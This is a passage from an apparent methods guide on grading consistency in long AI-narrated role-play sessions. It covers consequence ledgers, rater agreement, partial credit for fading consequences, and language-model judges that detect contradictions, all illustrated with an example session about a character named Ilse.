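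The results are also in doubt because Li and colleagues counted all 1,000 planted errors as real. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, at least three people checked each planted error, and only about 70 percent of the edited stories passed. If a similar share of the 1,000 would have failed because they were not true contradictions, the recall figures for both the novelists and the program are too low. Precision may also be too low, since a genuine mistake that nobody planted would count as a false alarm.

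The novelists also had no ledger. To notice that a character's eyes had changed color, they had to remember the color from several thousand words earlier, in one of about a hundred stories they read that day. The experiment is good evidence that people miss most contradictions when they read quickly and rely on memory, but it is a poor estimate of how many they would catch with a ledger and enough time. It also gives no reason to rely on the program alone, which missed 450 of the 1,000 errors without either of those handicaps.

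### Giving raters a list

It is better to tell raters where to look. Before rating starts, someone who won't rate the session reads it alongside the ledger and lists the opportunities by turn number. This person should select scenes by type, using the last field of each ledger entry, so that the list includes every climb and every visit to Harl, not just those that look wrong. The list is then final, except that raters may report a passage it missed.

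Published agreement figures support this approach. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), Chang, Tomanek and colleagues gave annotators model-written answers and the arguments each answer was supposed to include. Five annotators checked each answer, and they agreed more on whether an argument was missing than on whether the model had added one of its own. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024), three annotators marked each item of the input data as mentioned, omitted or distorted in the generated text. These labels are close to honored, omission and reversal.

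Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNaC*, gave annotators no such list. Three experts and a group of crowdworkers read summaries of books and films (the experts read only book summaries) and marked the exact words where they saw a problem. The labels included one for inconsistencies and one for missing references, where the text mentions an event as if the reader already knew about it. For Chang and colleagues and for Goyal and colleagues, the table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

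| Study | Label | What annotators received | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Fits or contradicts the book | One claim at a time | 0.78 |
| Chang and colleagues | Argument left out | List of required arguments | 0.73 |
| Chang and colleagues | Argument added | List of required arguments | 0.60 |
| *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* | Mentioned, omitted or distorted | List of data items | 0.56 to 0.69 |
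| Goyal and colleagues | Missing reference | Text only | 0.25 experts, 0.10 crowd |
| Goyal and colleagues | Inconsistency | Text only | 0.18 experts, 0.13 crowd |

The lists can't explain the whole gap because the tasks also differ. Goyal and colleagues required annotators to agree on the exact words. Merging overlapping marks raised agreement on inconsistencies to 0.29 for experts and 0.21 for crowdworkers, but every study that told annotators what to check reached at least 0.56. Agreement was also low, at 0.19, when three crowdworkers rated the overall coherence of 100 summaries on a five-point scale.

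### Two raters, two passes

Two raters then work through the session separately. They shouldn't know which narrator produced it, what the other rater marked or what verdict a judge gave. On the first pass, they read in story order and answer the six questions at each listed opportunity. On the second, they follow one entry at a time from the turn that created it to the end of the session. A rater who is tracking only E1 is less likely to miss the rope.

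The second pass is worthwhile because raters miss more errors than they invent. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) reports 418 errors in 21 texts that programs had written from data. Annotators disagreed most often because one of them hadn't marked an error, and in most of those cases the error was real. Goyal and colleagues found that their crowdworkers' marks were usually right, even when only one worker had made them, so they combined all three annotators' marks instead of taking a majority vote, which would have discarded many real errors.

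Reading Ilse's 60,000 words takes four hours at 250 words a minute. Yu and colleagues' annotators needed about ten minutes for each case, although they already knew the books well. At ten minutes each, the six passages add another hour, not counting the second pass.

### Agreement and disputes

Agreement should be reported separately for each verdict. Suppose two raters each mark 5 reversals among 100 passages, and 3 of the passages they mark are the same. They agree on 96 of the 100, but 93 of those are passages that neither marked. Positive agreement is the share of all marks that fall on passages both raters marked, which here is 6 of 10, or 60 percent. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), which sorts false claims about climate change into types, reports this measure because kappa and alpha can be misleadingly low for rare labels.

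Separate figures also show which verdicts to trust. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents doing software work, two reviewers annotated the same 32 records and agreed on all of them about whether the agent had ever observed the relevant behavior on screen. They agreed much less on labels for the stages of the agent's work, often because one chose "not observed" and the other "unknown", and the paper treats those labels as exploratory. Session graders can expect similar trouble telling "omission" from "no opportunity", which is another reason to identify the opportunities first.

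A third reader decides the disputes and should see every passage that at least one rater marked, because a single mark is often correct. In *CUA-SWE*, this step covered 110 differences and changed 17 of the first reviewer's labels. The third reader also shouldn't know which passages are in dispute. Roy's study hid the disputes by having a reviewer re-rate eight test answers on which the reviewer and the judge had disagreed, mixed in random order with twelve on which they had agreed. The reviewer changed six of the disputed scores, all toward the judge's, and none of the 62 scores on the other answers. This check would have missed any mistakes that the reviewer and the judge shared.

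Some disputes come from gaps in the instructions. In an earlier round of Roy's study, a reviewer examined seven disputed judgments, found the judge wrong in all of them, and traced each mistake to such a gap. In one case, the judge had treated a missing safeguard as unsafe advice, which confuses an omission with a reversal. When a third reader sees the same dispute several times, the better fix is to rewrite the question and have both raters grade the affected passages again.

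Other disputes have no right answer. Most of the cases that Yu and colleagues' annotators couldn't resolve came from different readings of a character, or from something the author had left ambiguous. The third reader needs an "unresolved" verdict for these, and the session report should include a count of them. Tam's joke is the most likely candidate in Ilse's session.

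## Giving partial credit when a consequence fades

Two of the six passages in Ilse's session show a consequence that has weakened. On day 24 she runs on the ankle she sprained on day 2, and on day 35 Tam jokes with her, 25 days after he saw her betray a friend. A yes-or-no rule handles these passages badly. If the consequence must still be visible, the healed ankle fails and Tam's one wary glance passes, which is backwards. If it's enough that time could explain the change, the ankle passes, but so does almost any grudge the narrator has dropped, because people sometimes forgive each other within a month.

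A grader needs to know how strong a consequence should still be on a given date, which depends mostly on how that kind of consequence ends.

### How consequences end

| How it ends | Entry | What the passage of time does |
|---|---|---|
| Never | E1, lost hand; E3, Oren's death | Leaves the fact as it is |
| Healing | E2, sprained ankle | Weakens it until nothing is left |
| Discharge | E4, debt | Makes it more pressing after the due date |
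| Someone's decision | E5, ban from Harl | Changes little until the magistrate lifts it |
| Repair of a relationship | E6, Tam's distrust | Weakens it, but seldom ends it |

Even a permanent fact has an aftermath that can fade. Ilse's hand won't grow back, but the wound will stop hurting and she may learn to tie knots with her teeth. Oren stays dead, but his widow's anger may soften over a year or two. The grader should check the fact itself with a yes or no and give partial credit only for the aftermath. If Ilse ties a knot quickly with one hand on day 300, the difficulty has plausibly faded, but if she uses two hands, the passage is a reversal regardless of the date.

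A ban can weaken in a similar way. The guards at Harl should recognize Ilse after 18 days, but after ten years they may not, although the ban still stands.

Feelings are harder to grade because one event may cause several, which fade at different speeds. Tam is probably furious on day 10, and the fury could pass within a week. His distrust of Ilse will probably last longer, since she has given him no new reason to trust her. He risks little by joking with her, so a joke is weak evidence that the distrust has gone. A better test would be a scene in which trusting her is risky, such as a night when one of them has to guard the money. If Tam joked with her at supper and then slept with the purse under his head, the narration would honor E6 in full.

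### Counting in story time

The ledger uses story time, so a single turn can change what an entry requires. Suppose the narrator had followed the sprain at turn 15 with "Three weeks later, Ilse reached the coast." Turn 16 would then fall on day 23, and a healed ankle would be an ordinary recovery.

A time skip applies to every entry, but it explains only the changes that time alone can bring about. Three weeks can heal an ankle, but repaying a debt, lifting a ban or reconciling two people requires somebody in the story to act. The rule against imagining unseen events applies to skipped weeks too. The narrator can supply the missing event in a short phrase, such as "three weeks later, after selling her horse to pay the moneylender", which explains why the debt is gone.

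Time skips can also create opportunities. If the narration jumps from day 20 to day 41, it passes day 30, when the debt is due, so the next scene in which money or the lender could matter counts as an opportunity.

Narrators are often vague about how much time has passed. "Some weeks later" might mean two weeks or six, so the grader should accept any description that would be plausible at either end of that range. An injured ankle could still be a little stiff after two weeks and completely healed after six, so both descriptions should pass.

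### A proposed scoring rule

No study has tested the rule proposed below. It rates how strongly a consequence shows in a passage, from 0 to 3.

| Severity | Meaning | Ilse's ankle | Tam's distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No visible effect | She runs without pain. | He treats her as he did before. |
| 1 | A passing sign | She winces once on the stairs. | He gives her one wary glance. |
| 2 | It changes what someone does | She takes the longer, flatter road. | He won't let her hold the money. |
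| 3 | It dominates the scene | She can't put weight on the foot. | He refuses to travel with her. |

When a consequence enters the ledger, the keeper writes down the lowest and highest plausible severity after various lengths of story time. Each pair of values is the entry's band for that date. The schedule for E2 and E6 might look like this.

| Story time since the event | E2, sprained ankle | E6, Tam's distrust |
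|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| 1 week | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 weeks | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 months | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 year | 0 | 1 to 2 |

These values suit a mild sprain and a serious betrayal. A torn ligament would need higher numbers for longer, and distrust over a small lie could reach 0 without any reconciliation.

Grading an opportunity then takes four steps.

1. Before reading the passage, the grader works out how much story time has passed and takes the band from the last row the story has reached.
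2. The grader reads the passage and rates the narrated severity.
3. If the narrated severity is at or above the lowest plausible value, the credit is 1. Otherwise the credit is the narrated severity divided by the lowest plausible value.
4. If the narrated severity is above the highest plausible value and the story gives no cause, the grader logs a separate error and leaves the credit unchanged.

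For E2, 22 days have passed, so the lowest plausible severity is 0. Ilse runs without pain, which also rates 0, so the credit is 1. For E6, 25 days have passed and the lowest plausible severity is 2. Tam's glance rates 1, so the credit is 1/2, or 0.5.

Suppose that on day 24 Ilse couldn't put any weight on the foot. The narrated severity would be 3 and the highest plausible value 1, so the grader would log an error unless she had twisted the ankle again. The credit would still be 1, because the narration still reflects the sprain. Deducting points would mix two different faults, forgetting and exaggeration. The separate log is needed because a narrator could otherwise earn a perfect score by making every old wound hurt in every scene.

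Omissions need no special treatment. At Harl's gate, the narrated severity is 0 and the lowest plausible value is well above 0, so the credit is 0. A reversal also gets 0, even if the consequence appears elsewhere in the same passage. After an explained change, the keeper writes a new schedule starting on the date of its cause. If Ilse had apologized to Tam on day 20 and he had half accepted, the lowest plausible value for day 35 might drop to 1, and the same wary glance would earn full credit.

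Partial credit is possible only when the lowest plausible value is 2 or 3. When it's 1, the narration either shows the consequence or doesn't. The division also treats severity 2 as exactly twice severity 1, which nobody could demonstrate for a grudge, so a credit of 0.5 should be read as "visible but clearly too weak", not as a measurement. A simpler rule could give half credit for everything between absent and fully shown, as Roy's rubric does for partly met items. But dividing has the advantage of giving a passing sign less credit than a real change in behavior when the lowest value is 3.

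### Estimating how long things last

The schedule can be no more accurate than the keeper's estimates. Research on how long ordinary statements stay true suggests how precise such estimates can be.

Wenzel and Jatowt (2024), in *Temporal Validity Change Prediction*, asked crowdworkers how long the information in a tweet would stay relevant, with eleven ranges to choose from, from less than a minute to more than a month. Two workers rated each of 2,996 tweets and disagreed on 1,558 (52 percent), which then went to a third worker for a vote. Some of these disagreements were probably between neighboring ranges. Still, the tweets described everyday matters, and it is harder to judge how long a betrayal between fictional companions stays relevant.

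Other workers then wrote three follow-up statements for each of 1,685 tweets. A follow-up could lengthen the time a tweet stayed true, shorten it or leave it unchanged. For example, "I am driving home from work" stays true for longer if the next message mentions a traffic jam. The best model identified the effect correctly in 89.6 percent of the 5,055 cases, and got all three follow-ups right for 72.6 percent of the tweets. ChatGPT, tested in July 2023, scored 66.3 and 29.3 percent. The researchers dropped tweets that workers expected to stay relevant for more than a month, which is roughly when grudges and debts begin to matter. The figures are also weak evidence about current models, and they cover only the direction of a change.

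The same effect occurs in a ledger. Ilse's ankle should recover sooner if a healer straps it and makes her rest than if she marches twenty miles on it the next morning. The keeper should adjust the schedule for such events, using only the narration so far. In most of Wenzel and Jatowt's cases, a follow-up moved the estimate by a single range, so one such detail will seldom justify a large adjustment.

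*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) deals with much longer periods. Zhang and Choi trained models to predict how long a fact will remain true, using durations from a database of facts and from news articles. The predictions were within three years of the correct duration for 65 percent of time-dependent facts from real search questions, compared with 11 percent when always guessing the average duration. A three-year error is harmless for a fact such as who holds a political office, but too large for predicting how long a sprain lasts.

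Their second experiment is directly relevant to the choice between a yes-or-no rule and partial credit. The researchers took two question-answering systems trained on 2018 data and tested them against the correct answers for 2021, almost half of which had changed. They tried two methods of lowering each system's confidence in answers that might be out of date. One kept full confidence until the fact's predicted duration had passed, then cut it to zero. The other reduced confidence gradually, according to the estimated probability that the fact was still true. The table shows the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, where lower is better.

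| Adjustment | System answering from memory | System searching Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| All or nothing | 0.185 | 0.268 |
| Gradual | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The gradual method did better for both systems, although the all-or-nothing method used duration estimates that were slightly more accurate on average. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grading method, because the two methods used different duration models, and the gradual method's model was more often within a year of the truth. But the result fits the problem with Ilse and Tam, because a hard cutoff treats an estimate of when something ends as exact when it is usually uncertain.

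Zhang and Choi also point out that common sense can distinguish events that last seconds from events that last years, but choosing between one year and two requires facts about the particular person or thing. In Ilse's session, common sense is enough to say that a sprain heals sooner than a betrayal, but whether Tam would stay wary for three weeks or six depends on facts about Tam. The keeper should look for evidence in the first fifty turns, such as an old quarrel that Tam still brings up, and cite it next to the schedule. The four severity levels are coarse because common sense alone doesn't support finer distinctions.

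### Asking a model for the dates

A keeper with hundreds of entries may want a language model to propose the schedules. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *STALE* while building a test of memory in AI assistants. They gave a model a change in a user's life, its date and a later question, and asked for the latest plausible date on which the change would still affect the answer. If the user had mentioned a duration, such as six weeks, the model was to calculate the end date. Otherwise, it was to use common sense for a temporary condition and choose a date far in the future for something lasting, such as a move to another city.

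The prompt is a useful template, but the researchers checked and revised the dates as they built the test and don't report how accurate they were. The prompt also asks for only one of the two dates a schedule needs. The latest date on which Ilse's ankle could still hurt shows when the highest plausible severity falls to 0. The keeper also has to ask for the earliest date by which the ankle could be fully healed, which shows when the lowest plausible severity falls to 0.

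Chao and colleagues measured whether a model detects that an old statement no longer holds when nobody says so. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The test has 400 such scenarios, each embedded in roughly 150,000 tokens of conversation, with three questions per scenario. Of the language models tested without added memory software, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2 percent correct. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent. Another model graded the answers, and its scores matched those of human graders on 95.8 percent of a sample of 240.

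The wording of the question made a large difference. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the later statement changes | Asked whether the old statement still holds | Asked a question that assumes it does |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact, as when a Seattle resident sets up utilities in Portland | 92% | 30% |
| A different fact that undermines the old one, as with the broken leg | 69% | 14% |

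Anyone asking a model for a schedule should therefore avoid leading questions. Someone who asks "How should Tam's deep distrust show on day 35?" has already assumed that the distrust is still deep. It is safer to describe the betrayal, give both dates, and ask for the least and the most distrust that would be believable.

The lower scores in the second row point to another risk, which is that an event can change an entry's schedule without mentioning the entry. If an invading army captures Harl on day 20 and removes its magistrate, the ban may stop mattering even though nobody in the story talks about it. The researchers' prototype reached 68.0 percent with a weaker underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, by checking each new statement on arrival to see which older facts it affected. A keeper can do the same by reviewing all open entries after any major event.

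These results don't show whether a model can judge gradual fading. Each scenario contains one change, and Chao and colleagues say they left out slow drift without a clear trigger. Tam's distrust, which fades over 25 days, is an example of such drift. People should check a model's proposed schedules, especially those for relationships.

### Keeping the original wording

The quotation in each ledger entry also helps in estimating durations, because summaries tend to make temporary things sound permanent. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) had three language models record statements as short notes. The statements came in pairs that differed only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left the other statement's form alone.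 The opposite never happened. The memory program mem0 also dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104.

Such small changes affected later estimates. In an exploratory test, three models read an eight-month-old note and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to still be true. They rated the "is working" notes 16 to 32 points lower than the "works" notes. The wording affected what models did with the notes less consistently. Without checking with the user, GLM-5.2 acted on 64 percent of the "works" notes and 40 percent of the "is working" notes, but several other models showed no difference and one showed the reverse.

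In a ledger, "Ilse is limping" could become "Ilse limps", which sounds like a lifelong condition, and the schedule would then require a limp on day 24. "Tam won't speak to her for now" could lose "for now" in the same way. Telling the model to preserve the tense doesn't reliably prevent this. Panthi and colleagues found that this instruction eliminated the problem for some models and made it worse for two others.

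### The risk of rewarding softness

The main objection to partial credit is that it can reward a narrator for softening every consequence. A narrator can describe one wary glance from Tam in six words and get half the credit. A developer who selects or trains narrators by this score could end up with one that mentions every consequence briefly and lets none of them affect the story.

Reporting a strict result beside the graded one makes this visible. The strict result is the share of opportunities that earn full credit, and the graded result is the average credit. For example, three narrators might each have ten scenes in which Tam's distrust should rate at least 2.

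| Narrator | What the ten scenes show | Strict | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One wary glance in every scene | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | Distrust changes what Tam does in five scenes and is absent from five | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | No distrust in any scene | 0 | 0 |

A and B get the same graded result, and A and C get the same strict result, but using both results distinguishes all three. The strict result still depends on the schedule, so Ilse's healed ankle passes under both.

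The grader, too, can soften a consequence, so the keeper fixes the schedule in advance, along with the rest of the entry. If the grader lowered the required severity of Tam's distrust from 2 to 1 after reading the joke, the credit would rise from 0.5 to 1.

One keeper's numbers may still be unusual, so several people should set the schedule independently. With three people, the grader can reasonably use the middle value. If they put the lowest plausible value for Tam's distrust at 1, 2 and 3, the glance would earn 1, 0.5 and 0.33 respectively, and the middle value gives 0.5. The report should also state the range, because the score here depends more on who set the schedule than on the narrator. The disagreements among Wenzel and Jatowt's crowdworkers suggest that such cases will be common.

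None of these measures stops a narrator from escaping consequences by skipping time. Each "two months later" lets injuries heal and lowers how strong the schedule requires every grudge to be, and the grader has to accept this because the time has passed in the story. Once a consequence's lowest plausible value is 0, the narration gets full credit whether or not it shows the consequence. A report should therefore state how many full credits came from passages where that value was 0.

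## Using a language model to find contradictions

A person needs four hours to read Ilse's session carefully, so anyone grading many sessions will want a language model judge to do some of the grading. Contradictions are a good place to start because the judge can quote both conflicting passages. Researchers have tried comparing sentences in pairs, searching the finished text, and checking each new turn against a ledger.

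### Comparing sentences two at a time

The simplest method uses an entailment model, a small language model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A program splits the story into sentences, runs the model on every pair in both orders, and reports the pair the model scores as most likely to be a contradiction.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* tested this method in 2025. The method was likely to struggle because an entailment model compares only two sentences at a time, while the paper's definition of a continuity error, given earlier, depends on the whole story and on what readers know about the world. In *Citizen Kane*, for example, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to find out what his last words meant. Viewers can infer that nobody heard those words without the film stating it.

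The researchers made their test stories by planting errors in old tales, in five steps.

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes.
2. It rates how much each fact matters to the later acts. The researchers keep only facts of middling importance, because changing a trivial one may affect nothing and changing a central one can ruin the story.
3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the story as if one of these facts were false.
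4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. GPT-4o looks at the changed lines and decides five times whether they create an error. The story stays in only if the answer is yes at least four times.

In one of these tales, a family lays out a feast for the trolls who invade its house every Christmas Eve. In the altered version, the trolls arrive and are puzzled not to find their usual feast. After people checked the results, the researchers had 207 flawed stories and added 207 unaltered ones. The stories averaged 731 words.

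A detector earned a point for a sound story if it reported no error. For a flawed story, it had to report an error and mark at least one correct sentence on each side of the contradiction. A detector that always answered "no error" would therefore score 0.50. The entailment model scored 0.04, although it had been right 91 percent of the time on a standard test of single pairs. It flagged nearly every story and usually chose the wrong sentences.

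The number of pairs explains much of this. A story of 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs, so a model that wrongly flags one pair in a hundred will raise about 15 false alarms per story. Ilse's session would have about 4,000 sentences at 15 words each, which makes 16 million pairs. Even one mistake per 100,000 pairs would produce 160 false alarms.

Sentences are also easy to misjudge in isolation. "Ilse lay asleep" and "Ilse ran for the gate" look contradictory until the reader learns that they describe different nights. "The chain took her left hand off at the wrist" and "She climbed the rope hand over hand" could pass as unrelated, because the second sentence doesn't name Ilse.

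### Reading a whole story at once

General language models did better because they could read the whole story. The researchers also tried a longer set of 200 fairy tales, which averaged 2,703 words each. The table uses the same score as before.

| Detector | Shorter stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Entailment model | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before it answers | 0.58 | 0.42 |
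| o1, medium reasoning effort | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| English majors | 0.68 | Not tested |

On the shorter stories, the best unaided model came within a point of the English majors. On the longer ones, no model did much better than always answering "no error". Models with similar scores could still have opposite faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 77 percent of the flawed stories, but only 53 percent of the stories it flagged were flawed. o1 flagged just 29 percent of the flawed stories, and 76 percent of the stories it flagged were flawed, so most of its score came from correctly not flagging sound stories.

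Some of the false alarms came from the bluffs mentioned earlier. In the tale of the trolls, a traveler's white bear chases them out of the house. A year later, a troll asks the householder, Halvor, whether he still has his big cat. Halvor answers that she is at home with seven kittens, all fiercer than she is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported an error because the bear belonged to the traveler, not Halvor, but Halvor is bluffing to keep the trolls away. A judge could make the same mistake if Ilse told a guard at Harl that she had never been to the town.

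Fairy-tale magic also caused false alarms. In another tale, a dead dog appears in court and saves his master by telling the judge what happened. The model wrongly flagged this as magic the story had not established, although the dog had been talking since the opening paragraphs.

Some apparent false alarms were real errors already in the original stories. People reviewed 37 errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported in unaltered stories and accepted 8 as real. The researchers removed such cases before calculating the final scores.

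These models are now well out of date, so their results can't show how well a 2026 judge would do. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which trains models to answer the yes-or-no version of the test, still uses the original results for comparison, including 63 percent accuracy for o3-mini.

In a newer study, Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in stories of up to 100,000 words and gave the stories to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model reported all 120 and put 119 in the right category. But it also reported a contradiction of the targeted type in 25 percent of the control pairs, which were included to reveal false alarms. It found some kind of fault in 79 percent of them, mostly a change of style caused by the inserted text. False alarms were a much bigger problem than missed errors for this judge, though planted contradictions may be easier to spot than the ones a narrator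 makes.

### Searching a finished text

When a judge reads a whole story and gives one answer, a grader has little to check. ConStory-Checker, the program by Li and colleagues, divides the search for contradictions into four stages and uses the model o4-mini as its judge. The stages would work like this on Ilse's session.

1. **Extract.** The judge searches the text with a separate prompt for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the world, factual detail, and style. The prompts describe 19 types of error. One tells the judge to look for scars and other identifying features that appear or disappear, so it might extract both the loss of the hand and the climb.
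2. **Pair.** The judge compares the extracted passages two at a time and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. **Record evidence.** For every contradiction, the judge gives its reasoning, quotes both passages with their positions, and names the type of error.
4. **Report.** The program saves the findings in a fixed format, with the exact position of each quotation in the text.

The extraction stage avoids most of the pairs that overwhelmed the entailment model, and the quotations let a person check a finding without rereading the session. But the judge will miss a contradiction unless it extracts both passages, and it may overlook one that isn't suspicious by itself, such as a woman climbing a rope. This may partly explain why the program missed 450 of 1,000 planted errors.

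Comparing passages in pairs can also miss an explanation. If a healer had given Ilse a new hand at turn 60, the injury at turn 8 and the climb at turn 70 would still look contradictory side by side, because the explanation is in a third passage. Some of the prompts ask the judge to find changes "without explanation", but the report has no field where the judge must record whether it looked for one.

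This kind of search is still useful alongside a ledger because it can find contradictions in facts that nobody recorded. If Tam's eyes are gray at turn 12 and brown at turn 95, a judge that checks only the ledger's six entries will miss the change. A keeper can also use the findings to look for gaps in the ledger.

### Checking each turn against a ledger

Ma and colleagues built their test, NCP-Bench, around a ledger. Each of the test's 100 film-based worlds also has a list of plot steps, about 15 on average, and about 12 commitments, which are rules for the story. A commitment may require one event to come before another, a condition to hold for part of the story, or the player to reach a goal.

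1. **Play.** A model acting as the player writes one action, using only what the player's character could know. The narrator replies in at most 150 words.
2. **Conflict check.** The judge compares the reply with the ledger, the commitments and the player's action. It also sees a list of proposed changes to the ledger, which haven't taken effect yet. The narrator may block an action, but it has to acknowledge the attempt and explain the result.
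3. **Second confirmation.** If the judge reports a conflict, a second prompt reviews that finding and demands stronger evidence. If the conflict stands, the run ends.
4. **Fact update.** If there is no confirmed conflict, the program applies the proposed changes to the ledger.
5. **Progress check.** A model decides whether the current plot step has happened and which commitments the story has fulfilled. Unclear cases don't count.

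In the *Iron Man* world, for instance, the ledger begins with the fact that Tony Stark hasn't started building any armor. If the player writes that Stark activates his armor and flies away, and the narrator describes the takeoff, the reply contradicts the ledger. It also breaks a commitment that Stark's captors must force him to work for them before he builds the armor in secret.

This procedure suits long sessions because the judge doesn't have to remember or search for the original event. At turn 70, it would be given E1 with the quotation from turn 8. The conflict prompt also allows explained changes. It treats the ledger as a snapshot from the start of the turn, which the reply may alter if the reply itself establishes the change.

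A run ended in a conflict, in success if the story reached every required goal, or after 100 turns. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as both the player and the judge. The adversarial player tried to provoke mistakes by rushing the plot, making early accusations or testing the limits of the world.

| Narrator | Average turns | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
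| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of each narrator's 100 runs, and some rows add up to more than 100 because one reply can contain several kinds of conflict. After 20 turns, 42 percent of GPT-5.2's runs were still free of conflict, and every other narrator did worse. Of all 600 runs, 3.5 percent reached the 100-turn limit.

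These narrators produced conflicts even though their prompt included the current ledger and the commitments, so giving a narrator the ledger doesn't guarantee that its narration will be consistent with it. The prompt also made advancing the current plot step their highest priority, which may have led to some of the conflicts.

The ledger holds passing facts, such as where people are, as well as lasting consequences, so the percentages don't measure how often narrators drop the lasting ones. In the *Alien* world, the ledger listed Dallas on the bridge, and the narrator then had him standing in a doorway without saying how he got there. The judge counted this as a fact conflict, although Dallas could have walked there. An example from *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* is much closer to a reversal. A fully inflated raft appears deflated in a later scene, and nothing in between explains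 the change.

A narrator can also avoid conflicts by letting little happen. In the *Iron Man* world, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but completed only one of 13 plot steps. Such caution may help explain why GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the six models, outlasted four newer ones. A human author who narrated the *Iron Man* world completed all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict, and in another session lasted 100 turns and completed five. The human pilot was small and covered only that world, but it shows the task is possible.

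### How much the player matters

Because most people who role-play aren't trying to break the story, Ma and colleagues repeated the test with a cooperative player. GPT-4o-mini was the narrator and GPT-5.4-mini was the judge. Each column covers 100 runs.

| Result | Adversarial player | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22.2 | 46.1 |
| Runs with a fact conflict | 60 | 56 |
| Runs with a commitment conflict | 26 | 9 |
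| Runs in which the narrator ignored the player | 13 | 18 |
| Runs without a conflict | 5 | 19 |

Fact conflicts were less than half as frequent per turn with the cooperative player as with the adversarial player, though the cooperative runs lasted about twice as long. With the adversarial player, 60 runs had a fact conflict in about 2,200 turns (2.7 per 100 turns), compared with 56 runs in about 4,600 turns (1.2 per 100 turns) with the cooperative player.

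Ignored actions rose from 13 to 18, and the researchers suggest this is because cooperative players write more that a narrator has to acknowledge. But the rate per 100 turns fell from about 0.6 to 0.4, so the longer runs are enough to explain the increase.

In a further comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system called HiAgent. With the adversarial player, the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns, and the number of runs with commitment conflicts dropped from 26 to 4. But 59 runs still had a fact conflict, and the narrator ignored the player in 38 runs, up from 13. The researchers think that the memory summaries blurred the details of what the player had done. This is another reason for a session grader to report different kinds of error separately.

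### What the validation shows

The judge in NCP-Bench could report a false conflict or miss a real one. To test the judge, the researchers asked human experts to review 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini. The experts disputed only four, all of them fact conflicts in borderline cases where something in the world had changed or a character had learned something.

This is good evidence about false alarms, but it is almost no evidence about missed errors. Nearly every run ended in a reported conflict, so the experts were reviewing errors the judge had already found. When the judge misses a contradiction, the run continues and the experts have no finding to dispute. To count the misses, people would have to read a sample of the turns that passed, without knowing the judge's verdicts.

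The second confirmation is just as one-sided. It reviews only reported conflicts, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover missed errors, and it may discard real conflicts. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, adding a similar check to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised precision from 0.73 to 0.81 but cut recall from 0.83 to 0.63. On 207 flawed and 207 sound stories, that means about 33 fewer false alarms and 41 fewer flawed stories found. Whether this is a good trade depends on the number of sound passages per real error. A long session has a great many, which favors the second confirmation.

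Ma and colleagues also compared three judges, with GPT-4o-mini as the narrator each time.

| Result | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact conflict (runs) | 60 | 64 | 67 |
| Commitment conflict (runs) | 26 | 32 | 41 |
| Ignored the player (runs) | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| No conflict (runs) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Plot steps completed (%) | 16.6 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Commitments fulfilled (%) | 10.0 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

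The researchers report correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the judges, where 1 is a perfect match. These seem to compare summary figures rather than individual verdicts, since correlating the columns of this table gives the same range. The correlations are this high mostly because all three judges found fact conflicts more common than anything else.

Judges can report similar totals and still disagree about many of the runs. If two judges each report a fact conflict in 60 of 100 runs, they could have flagged the same 60 or have as few as 20 in common. The three judges probably didn't grade the same text, because each judge's ledger goes into the narrator's next prompt and the judge decides when the run stops. A better comparison would give every judge the same finished transcripts and match their findings passage by passage.

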